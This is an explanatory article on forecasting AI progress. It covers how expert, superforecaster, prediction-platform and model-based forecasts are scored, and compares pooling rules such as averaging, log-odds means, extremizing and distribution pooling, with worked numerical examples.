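# Combining expert and model-based forecasts of AI progress, and their accuracy on extreme outcomes

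## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and what counts as an extreme outcome

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. People make them in surveys, in forecasting tournaments, on prediction websites and with statistical models. Publishers usually pool many forecasts into one number, which is what most readers see and which can be far off. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting contests). They forecast, among other things, the year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters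 get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute.

It is hard to tell whether 2.3% was a bad forecast. If someone correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of many events, about one in 43 will happen, and this might have been one of them. Judging such forecasts requires some terms, starting with the forms in which people state them.

### Three forms of forecast, and how to convert them

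The simplest forecast is the probability that an event will happen by a given date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the probabilities that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work). The median superforecaster gave this a 1.0% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

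In other cases, forecasters assign probabilities to the possible scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by a fixed date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

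The third form of forecast specifies an achievement and gives a probability distribution over when it will happen. For "advanced AI", defined as a system that passes four listed tests, Hadshar reports a superforecaster median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120.

A distribution over arrival dates gives the probability that an event happens by any given date, which is the share of the distribution at or before that date. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on the large forecasting platform Metaculus, also concerns the Olympiad. At one point its users' pooled distribution had a lower quartile of 14 March 2025, a median of 12 June 2026 and an upper quartile of 27 June 2028, so they gave the event a 25% chance of happening by the first date, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. The last day of 2025 is 292 days into the 455-day gap between the first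 two dates, so linear interpolation gives a probability of 25 + 25 × 292/455, or about 41%, by the end of that year.

Probabilities for a few dates give only some points on a cumulative curve, so a reader who wants a median or another percentile has to estimate the rest of the curve. The superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 put their median year for Bostrom's affirmation between those dates, at about 2077 if the curve is a straight line between them. The figures aren't enough to calculate their 90th percentile, because a quarter of the probability lies beyond 2100 and isn't assigned to specific dates.

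A forecast of scores can be converted into a forecast of dates by choosing a threshold score s. Let S(t) be the best score any system has reached by date t, and let T(s) be the date some system first reaches s. The best score never falls, so S(t) ≥ s exactly when T(s) ≤ t, and the two statements must have the same probability.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel for two versions of a forecast about AI time horizons. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030.

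The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another one and a quarter doublings, or nine months at that pace, but the experts' answers imply three or four years. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or few of them may have checked one answer against the other. The superforecasters' medians, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply a much milder slowdown.

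Conditional dates need one more step. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then, supposing they do, a median year of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and even odds arrive only in the late 2050s. (The multiplication is exact for one person and approximate for medians over many people.)

### Who makes the forecasts

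A judgmental forecast is made by a person who weighs evidence without a fixed formula, while a model-based forecast is calculated from data using a stated model, such as a fitted trend. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the price of a building. A statistical model can estimate the price from comparable properties and recent market trends. If a newspaper then reports that the foundations next door are shifting, anyone can see that the price will fall, but it is hard to include that report in the model.

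Most judgmental forecasts of AI come from domain experts, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the field rather than their forecasting record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that these experts have direct knowledge of technical progress but that their survey answers change with the wording of the question. Expert samples can also be very small. Only five AI experts answered the tournament's question about Bostrom, so their median of 9% by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, is weak evidence of how the two groups differ.

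*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the same standing panel, uses "superforecaster" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The term also covers highly accurate forecasters whom the company Good Judgment Inc. picked from its public site, Good Judgment Open. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and Hadshar sees limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields like AI or to forecasts over decades.

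Members of the public serve mostly as a comparison group. On the 2022 tournament's resolved questions, a sample of educated members of the public scored about level with a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. In the 2026 panel the public's median year for the 8-hour time horizon was 2037, later than the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. (Superforecasters, then, are not always the cautious group.)

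Prediction platforms continuously pool forecasts from anyone who signs up. Some, like Metaculus, score their users, while others are markets where the price of a bet serves as the probability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. Sarma and colleagues find that platforms react quickly and have a strong record on short, well-specified questions. They trust platforms less on distant questions, partly because bettors' money stays tied up until a question resolves.

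Most statistical models of AI progress start from either computing power or a measured trend. Those that start from computing power estimate when there will be enough of it to match an anchor such as the human brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model that used METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival date of an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI.

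Language models also make forecasts now, and they don't fit neatly into the division between judgmental and model-based methods. They are software, but they read the news and weigh it much as a person does, so Alur and colleagues call their forecasts judgmental. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

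### Calibration, sharpness and two penalties

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with frequency p. For example, if a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of fifty events and about ten happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. If twenty-five happen, the probabilities were far too low. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, which is partly why the 2.3% is hard to judge.

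Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. A forecaster who is 80% confident that a benchmark score will fall between 45% and 55% gives a sharper forecast than one who is 80% confident that it will fall between 20% and 80%, even if the score turns out to be 75%.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still not very useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this with a simulation that can be read as weather. Each day's outcome is a random draw around a state of the atmosphere, μ, which itself varies from day to day. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues a normal distribution around it with variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster issues the same long-run distribution every day, a normal distribution around zero with variance 2. Over 10,000 repetitions, both pass the standard check of calibration, but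 the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider. They recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts that are still calibrated.

Scoring rules reward both properties with a single number. Write q for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the two standard formulas:

Brier score = (q − y)²

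Log penalty = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

The log penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. Lower is better for both the log penalty and the Brier score. Good Judgment Open grades its users by the Brier score and Metaculus by the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits the logarithmic rule to a 1952 proposal by Good.

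The superforecasters gave the Olympiad event a 2.3% probability. It happened, so y = 1, the Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the log penalty is −ln 0.023 = 3.77. Both would have been close to zero if it had not happened.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
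| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the event happens, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% receives a Brier penalty only 14% larger than the domain experts' 8.6%, because the Brier score cannot exceed 1. The log penalty has no upper limit, and the superforecasters' is 54% larger than the experts'. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite log penalty. Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest at q = p. The expected log penalty is also lowest at q = p.

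In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, bet on the same Olympiad milestone. Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky put 16%. They scored the bet by the difference between their log penalties, measured in bits (logarithms to base 2). A gold would give Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, and no gold would give Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. The forecaster who gives an unlikely event the lower probability will therefore usually gain a little, but will lose much more if the event happens.

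### What "extreme" can mean

A forecast is extreme when its probability is near 0 or 1, like the superforecasters' 1% probability that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Whether a forecast is extreme is clear when it is made and doesn't depend on the outcome.

People also call an outcome extreme when it lies far from today's level, even if forecasters expected it. The experts' median forecast, for example, was that the time horizon would more than double in eight months. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to that forecast, before the survey had closed. Similarly, the MATH result in Steinhardt's contest for 2023 was 69.6%, more than five times what the 2021 forecasters had expected for June 2022. But it fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast.

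A tail outcome is one to which a forecast gave a low probability, and 10% is a reasonable conventional cut-off. For a score or a date, any exact value has almost no chance, so we use the probability of a result at least as far out. Tail outcomes are then those below the forecaster's 10th percentile or above the 90th. Whether a jump in a benchmark score is a tail outcome therefore depends on whose forecast is used, although the size of the jump does not. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament show how much the choice of forecaster matters. Besides MATH and the Olympiad, they covered MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

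| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Tail outcome for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | superforecasters only |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | superforecasters only |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | neither group |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | both groups |

The Olympiad gold was a tail outcome for Christiano, who gave it an 8% chance, but not for Yudkowsky, who gave it 16%. On the play-money market Manifold, an early price for a similar question was 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%.

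Pooling the forecasts also changes which results count as tail outcomes. A simple average of the two groups' probabilities gives 15.4% for the MATH result and 16.1% for the MMLU result, so neither is a tail outcome for the pooled forecast, although both were for the superforecasters. The Olympiad gold is still a tail outcome, at 5.5%.

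## Combining probabilities of a single event

Averaging the superforecasters' and domain experts' probabilities is only one way to pool them. When forecasts are low and far apart, as forecasts of AI milestones often are, other rules can give very different results. Suppose five people give estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% for the chance that an AI will pass some test by the end of next year. Four common rules give pooled forecasts ranging from 1.9% to 13.6%.

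### Four rules and what drives them

Call the forecasters' probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the five forecasts is 13.6%, and two people's forecasts account for most of it. The 40% forecast contributes 8 percentage points and the 20% forecast contributes 4, while the other three contribute 1.6 combined.

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, or the average of the middle two if n is even. Here it is 5%. The other four forecasts can change without affecting the median, as long as two stay below 5% and two above.

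The geometric mean of odds works with odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. A 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The rule multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = o / (1 + o)

The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 0.667. Their geometric mean is 0.071, which is a probability of 6.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (−4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −1.39 and −0.41, with an average of −2.64) and converting back gives the same answer. On the log scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 9%, so one very low forecast can lower the pooled forecast a lot. If any forecast is exactly 0%, the pooled forecast is 0% regardless of the others.

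Extremizing takes a pooled forecast and raises its odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremized odds = oᵃ

Raising the odds to the power a is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 1.5, the pooled odds fall from 0.071 to 0.019 and the forecast falls from 6.6% to 1.9%, which is lower than the forecasts of four of the five people. The fall comes from the choice of a and from treating 50% (where the odds are 1) as neutral, not from any single forecaster. Any forecast below 50% goes down, and any forecast above 50% goes up.

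The table shows how each rule responds when one person at either end changes their mind.

| Rule | Original five | Lowest says one in a million | Highest says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.6% | 13.4% | 21.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (a = 1.5) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% |

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

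The arithmetic mean is the right rule when the probabilities come from rival models and one of the models is roughly correct, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. If the five probabilities above come from five models that are equally likely to be the correct one, the chance of the event is exactly 13.6%.

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI forecasting, gives the example in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021) of someone who forecasts transformative AI twice, first assuming it will come from methods like those behind today's language models, then assuming it will come from emulated beings. These assumptions cannot both be true, so Sevilla would take the mean of the two forecasts.

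For people's all-things-considered opinions, Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds by default, partly because of how it handles new evidence. Suppose some news arrives that is three times as likely if the AI is going to pass the test as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, every forecaster should triple their odds. The geometric mean then triples too, and the pooled forecast goes from 6.6% to 17.6%. The arithmetic mean goes from 13.6% to 26.4%, and its odds rise only 2.3-fold. A group using the mean would therefore get one answer by pooling first and updating afterwards, and another by updating first. (The median also passes this test when the number of forecasters is odd.)

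But averaging log odds can create a different inconsistency, in which the probabilities of all the possible outcomes don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the arithmetic mean gives each a third. The same thing can happen to forecasts of an AI milestone if someone splits "by 2030" into separate years and pools the forecasts for each year separately.

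On many questions the choice of pooling rule barely matters. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 60% have a mean of 46.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 46.3%, though in the five-forecaster example one is twice the other. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021), Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared a large set of pooling rules on three datasets and found that most were very similar in accuracy, although most beat the simple average and the median. Sevilla suspects that a set of experiments from 1978 found little difference between the two means because its probabilities were in a range where they nearly agree.

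### Why a pooled forecast can be too timid

The usual argument for extremizing is that forecasters know different things. Suppose five people all start from a 50% chance, or odds of 1. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each correctly says 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the five ratios and get odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, a probability of 88%. But combining the five forecasts by their mean, median or geometric mean of odds gives 60%.

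In symbols, let L₀ be the log odds everyone started from and L̄ the average of their log odds after seeing the evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the forecast that uses all of them has log odds of:

L₀ + n(L̄ − L₀)

If everyone instead saw the same evidence, the right answer would be L̄, with no extremizing. The right extremizing factor is n in the previous case and 1 in this one, so it depends on how much the evidence overlaps.

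*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that people who know they are missing information move their estimates towards 50%, because what they haven't seen might support the opposite conclusion. They are right to do so, and it can make them better calibrated. But the group has more of the information than any one member, so its average is less confident than it should be. If each person's adjustment multiplies their log odds by some c below 1, extremizing with a = 1/c reverses it.

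Their other reason applies to the mean but not to the median. If the best available forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%, even when they are equally common in both directions. Averaging log odds should mostly avoid this, so the case for extremizing the geometric mean of odds depends on the hedging argument.

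Baron and colleagues tried this on the first year of a geopolitical tournament with 1,973 forecasters. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the value of a that gave each group's mean and median the lowest Brier score.

| Group and rule | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
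| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with the theory, the median needs less extremizing than the mean, and people who think they know more seem to hedge less. But the gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose a on the same questions they used for scoring. They also report that some questions had such surprising outcomes that the best a for them was negative, which moves the forecast to the other side of 50%. A single value of a is a compromise between those questions and the many where the crowd's forecast was on the right side of 50% but too close to it. In later work they found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

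*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) treats each expert's log odds as a noisy version of the best forecast's, systematically biased toward a probability of 50%. The resulting rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds and raises it to a fitted power. On 69 geopolitical events, with forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, it beat several widely used rules. According to a summary in *Aggregating forecasts*, these included the mean and the median, and the rule beat them even though the real forecasts did not follow the distribution the model assumes.

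A later study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, supports the idea that averaging leaves information unused. It separated three ways pooling can improve geopolitical forecasts: reducing bias, reducing noise and extracting information spread across forecasters. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical rules did all three.

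### How far to push when the overlap is unknown

People who pool forecasts rarely know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for a pooling rule that does reasonably well however the evidence overlaps, within limits. They assume that experts start from the same prior, reason correctly from their evidence and report honestly. They also assume a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each extra piece of evidence adds less the more one already has.

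Some condition like this is necessary. Suppose two experts each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits differ. Together they know the answer, but each can only forecast 50%. No pooling rule can recover the answer from those two forecasts. Something similar could happen with AI if one forecaster knew about a new training method, another knew how much computing power a company had, and only the two facts together suggested a breakthrough.

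Their rule takes the mean forecast m and moves it away from the prior by a factor d:

pooled forecast = m + (d − 1)(m − prior)

They illustrate it with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads raises their estimate of the chance of heads from the prior of 1/2 to 2/3. If both see heads, the right combined estimate is 3/4, which is 1.5 times as far from the prior as 2/3 is.

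In general, the best d depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. It is 1 when their evidence is identical and can be as high as the number of experts when their evidence is independent. Neyman and Roughgarden recommend a compromise value, which is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

A rule for combining forecasts can be scored by how much it reduces squared error relative to the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of that reduction, the plain mean guarantees 33.6%, and the extremized mean guarantees 41.2%. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. These are worst-case figures, so they don't show how much extremizing helps on typical questions.

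The proof also covers a different kind of extremizing from the one in the five-forecaster example. It applies to estimates of any real number, such as GDP growth, and moves the mean, rather than the log odds, away from the prior. With a prior of 50% and d = 1.53, it would turn the five forecasters' mean of 13.6% into −5.7%, which isn't a probability. People who multiply log odds by √3 take that number from the theorem, but its guarantee doesn't apply to their method.

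### Tests on Metaculus questions

Sevilla tested aggregation rules first on geopolitical tournaments and then on Metaculus. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* reports that the geometric mean of odds had beaten the mean and the median in two large evaluations. A commenter on the post scored weighted versions of several rules on 856 resolved questions. The geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the median, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.121 and a log penalty of 0.37 against 0.38. Sevilla thinks that how one weights the forecasters matters much more than which of these rules one uses.

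The results for extremizing depended on the factor. Sevilla's first extremized version didn't beat the other rules, but a second version with a smaller factor, 1.5, performed best. Sevilla later wrote in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) that this freedom to choose the factor is a reason to be sceptical of extremizing, because someone who tries enough values will find one that would have worked. Sevilla therefore took the factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, which depends only on the number of forecasters. That version performed well on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions.

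Sevilla also withdrew a recommendation to take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, without converting them to odds. This method pulls the pooled forecast towards zero. It did better than the geometric mean of odds on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, apparently because users had assigned events too high a probability, but the advantage had gone when Sevilla reran the test later. Extremizing could lose its advantage in the same way, because Metaculus's pooled forecasts had a history of underconfidence and would need less extremizing if users became more confident.

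### Away from what?

So far, extremizing has mostly meant moving away from 50%. The derivation above moves away from the forecasters' starting point, which is 50% only if they began with no view either way. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise say that an average should move away from the marginal mean, the value one would expect before seeing any of the forecasters' evidence. For a yes-or-no event, this is the base rate. With a reference point whose log odds are R, the general formula is:

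extremized log odds = R + a(L̄ − R)

Setting R = 0 gives the version that moves away from 50%. Other reference points change the five-forecaster result a great deal, even with the same a of 1.5:

| Reference point | Pooled forecast of 6.6% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 11.7% |

If milestones like this one happen 2% of the time, a pooled forecast of 6.6% means that the forecasters have, on balance, found evidence in favour. Combining their evidence should therefore raise the forecast, but extremizing away from 50% lowers it. In the extreme case where the five forecasters' evidence is fully independent, combining it would give a probability of 91% if they had started from 2%, but about one in 550,000 if they had started from 50%.

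*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also argues for measuring extremeness from the base rate, and finds that the average forecast should often be moved toward the base rate rather than away from it. On several public datasets, the paper's proposed rule made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did this much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The five forecasts fall on both sides of any base rate between 1% and 40%.

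The wording of a question can change the reference point. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) extends extremizing to questions with C possible answers by moving each probability away from 1/C. The reference point is therefore 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for a question with five date ranges. With a = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 6.6% would become 1.9% on the yes-or-no question and 3.6% as one of the five ranges, although the event and the evidence are the same.

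Han and Budescu also show how much the best power can vary between people. They took two economists' forecasts of euro-area inflation, made in the same quarter of 2001, and found the power that would have given each the best score. It was 3.91 for one, which makes the forecast much more extreme, and 0.62 for the other, which makes it less extreme. Neither value could be calculated until the outcome was known.

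### Do the premises hold for AI?

The argument for extremizing depends on forecasters having different evidence, but much of the important evidence about AI milestones is public. Forecasters read the same benchmark results, METR time-horizon estimates and company announcements, and on prediction platforms they can usually see each other's forecasts. Suppose this shared evidence brings everyone to log odds of S, and each of n forecasters then adjusts for something only they know. If the private evidence is independent, the forecast that uses all the evidence has log odds of S + n(L̄ − S), where L̄ is the forecasters' average log odds. Extremizing should therefore move the average away from S, the forecast of a well-informed person with no private information. If nobody knows much beyond the public evidence, L̄ is close to S and extremizing should change the average very little.

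Some forecasters may really have private evidence, for example because they work at an AI company and have used a model before its release. Suppose that is why one of the five said 40%. Extremizing from 6.6% to 1.9% would then take the pool further away from the best-informed person in it. (Rules that favour an informed minority try to avoid this.)

Forecasters can also share a mistake about the base rate. Suppose they all rely on the same slow historical trend, so that their log odds are all too low by e. Pooling doesn't remove e, because every forecast contains it, and extremizing away from 50% multiplies it by a. Extremizing away from the mistaken base rate instead leaves the error at its original size.

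On the 2022 tournament's Mathematical Olympiad question, for example, multiplying the log odds by √3 would have turned the superforecasters' 2.3% into 0.15% and the domain experts' 8.6% into 1.6%, moving both further from what happened. One surprising outcome doesn't show that extremizing is wrong on average, since even a method that helps on average will make some forecasts worse. But forecasts of AI progress are likely to share errors, because most draw on the same few trends and there are few similar past events from which to take a base rate. It is also hard to choose the multiplier a from experience, because an organiser would need many resolved questions from the same forecasters on similar topics, and most long-range AI questions haven't resolved.

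### How an AI forecasting system corrects its own pool

A similar problem arises in AI forecasting systems, which often pool several forecasts from one model. In Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, several AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them, runs further searches and produces one probability. The system then applies Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a coefficient and can also add a constant. Alur and colleagues omit the constant and, citing Neyman and Roughgarden, set the coefficient to √3, so the correction is the same as extremizing away from 50%.

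They do so mostly because language models hedge. A model might give a probability of 60% when 85% would be right, and Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this. In one example, a model had to estimate the chance that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. Its reasoning put the chance of survival at more than 99% for a random week, but it allowed for unknowns and answered 97%. This reason for extremizing is quite different from the argument about scattered evidence. Runs of the same model share their training and much of their news, so pooling them may not add much information. But if every run's forecast is too close to 50%, extremizing can still help, even with a single run.

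Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. A simple average of the model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 lowered it to 0.1076, and extremizing the average log odds by the same factor gave 0.1085. Learning the Platt coefficients from a different benchmark gave 0.1104, an improvement more than 40% smaller than with √3. The best coefficient for superforecasters' forecasts on the same questions was 1.72, almost exactly √3, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster.

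Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Forecasts near 0 or 1 could improve only slightly under the Brier score. For example, moving from 99.5% to 99.9% on an event that happens improves the score by only 0.000024. The test is therefore good evidence that extremizing helps a hedging model on moderately uncertain questions, but much weaker evidence on whether a forecast of 2% should become 0.1%, as it does under the same correction.

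## Combining whole distributions, and what each rule does to the tails

Many AI forecasts are whole distributions, for example over the year a milestone will arrive, and there are several ways to average them. Suppose two people forecast when an AI will pass some test. Both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of one year, one centered on the start of 2030 and the other on the start of 2034. One common averaging rule puts the chance that the AI passes after the start of 2035 at 7.9%, and two others put it at 0.13%.

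### Three ways to average curves

If we measure time in years from the start of 2030, the two forecasts are normal distributions with means 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1, and the question is about values above 5. Fᵢ(x) is the probability that forecaster i gives to values up to x. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two forecasters' curves have the same shape but are four years apart.

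The linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each x:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

At any date, the height of the pooled curve is midway between the heights of the two forecasters' curves. The pooled curve climbs to one half around 2030, stays almost flat for a while, and climbs the rest of the way around 2034. Its density has two humps. The earlier forecaster gives almost no chance to values above 5 and the later one gives 15.9%, so the pooled probability is 7.9%.

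Quantile averaging works horizontally. Let Qᵢ(p) be the value below which forecaster i puts probability p:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

The medians, 0 and 4, average to 2. The 90th percentiles, 1.28 and 5.28, average to 3.28. Averaging this way at every height gives an S-curve of the same shape, halfway between the other two, for a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. As *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes, quantile averaging keeps the forecasters' common shape when their curves differ only in position and width.

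The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities fᵢ(x), takes the nth root and rescales:

f(x) = (f₁(x) × … × fₙ(x))^(1/n) / c

Here c is the number that makes the total probability 1. The pool concentrates where the forecasts overlap, because a value gets a high density only if every forecaster gives it a reasonably high density. In the example, the exponents of the two normal densities, −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, average to −(x − 2)²/2 − 2. Rescaling by c cancels the constant −2, which again leaves a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1.

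| Rule | Mean | Variance | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance of 1.5 to 2.5 | Chance above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2 | 5 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Quantile averaging | 2 | 1 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 38.3% | 0.13% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2 | 1 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 38.3% | 0.13% |

The choice of rule changes the tail probability about sixtyfold without moving the mean. It also changes what counts as a tail outcome. The later forecaster's median date for the AI passing the test is the start of 2034. The chance of a date at least that late is 25% under the linear pool, compared with 2.3% under the other two rules.

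Unlike the other rules, the linear pool always gives an outcome at least 1/n of the probability that any one of the n forecasters gives it. If one forecaster in a hundred puts 50% on a breakthrough next year, the linear pool gives it at least 0.5%, however sure the other ninety-nine are that it won't happen. In the logarithmic pool, as with the geometric mean of odds, a single very low probability can pull the result down a long way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as an advantage of the logarithmic pool, because it gives weight to experts' judgement that something is very unlikely.

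### When the forecasters are not equally confident

Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give the same result in the example only because the two standard deviations are equal. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the linear pool with quantile averaging on two forecasts of epidemic case numbers, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. The table adds the logarithmic pool to that comparison.

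| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance below 90 | Chance above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 110 | 12.7 | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Quantile averaging | 110 | 7.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 116 | 6.3 | 0.002% | 1.3% |

The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the more confident forecaster, so its mean is 116 instead of 110. This almost eliminates the lower tail, but its upper tail is slightly fatter than the linear pool's, even though its standard deviation is half as large. So a narrower distribution doesn't always give a particular extreme outcome a lower probability.

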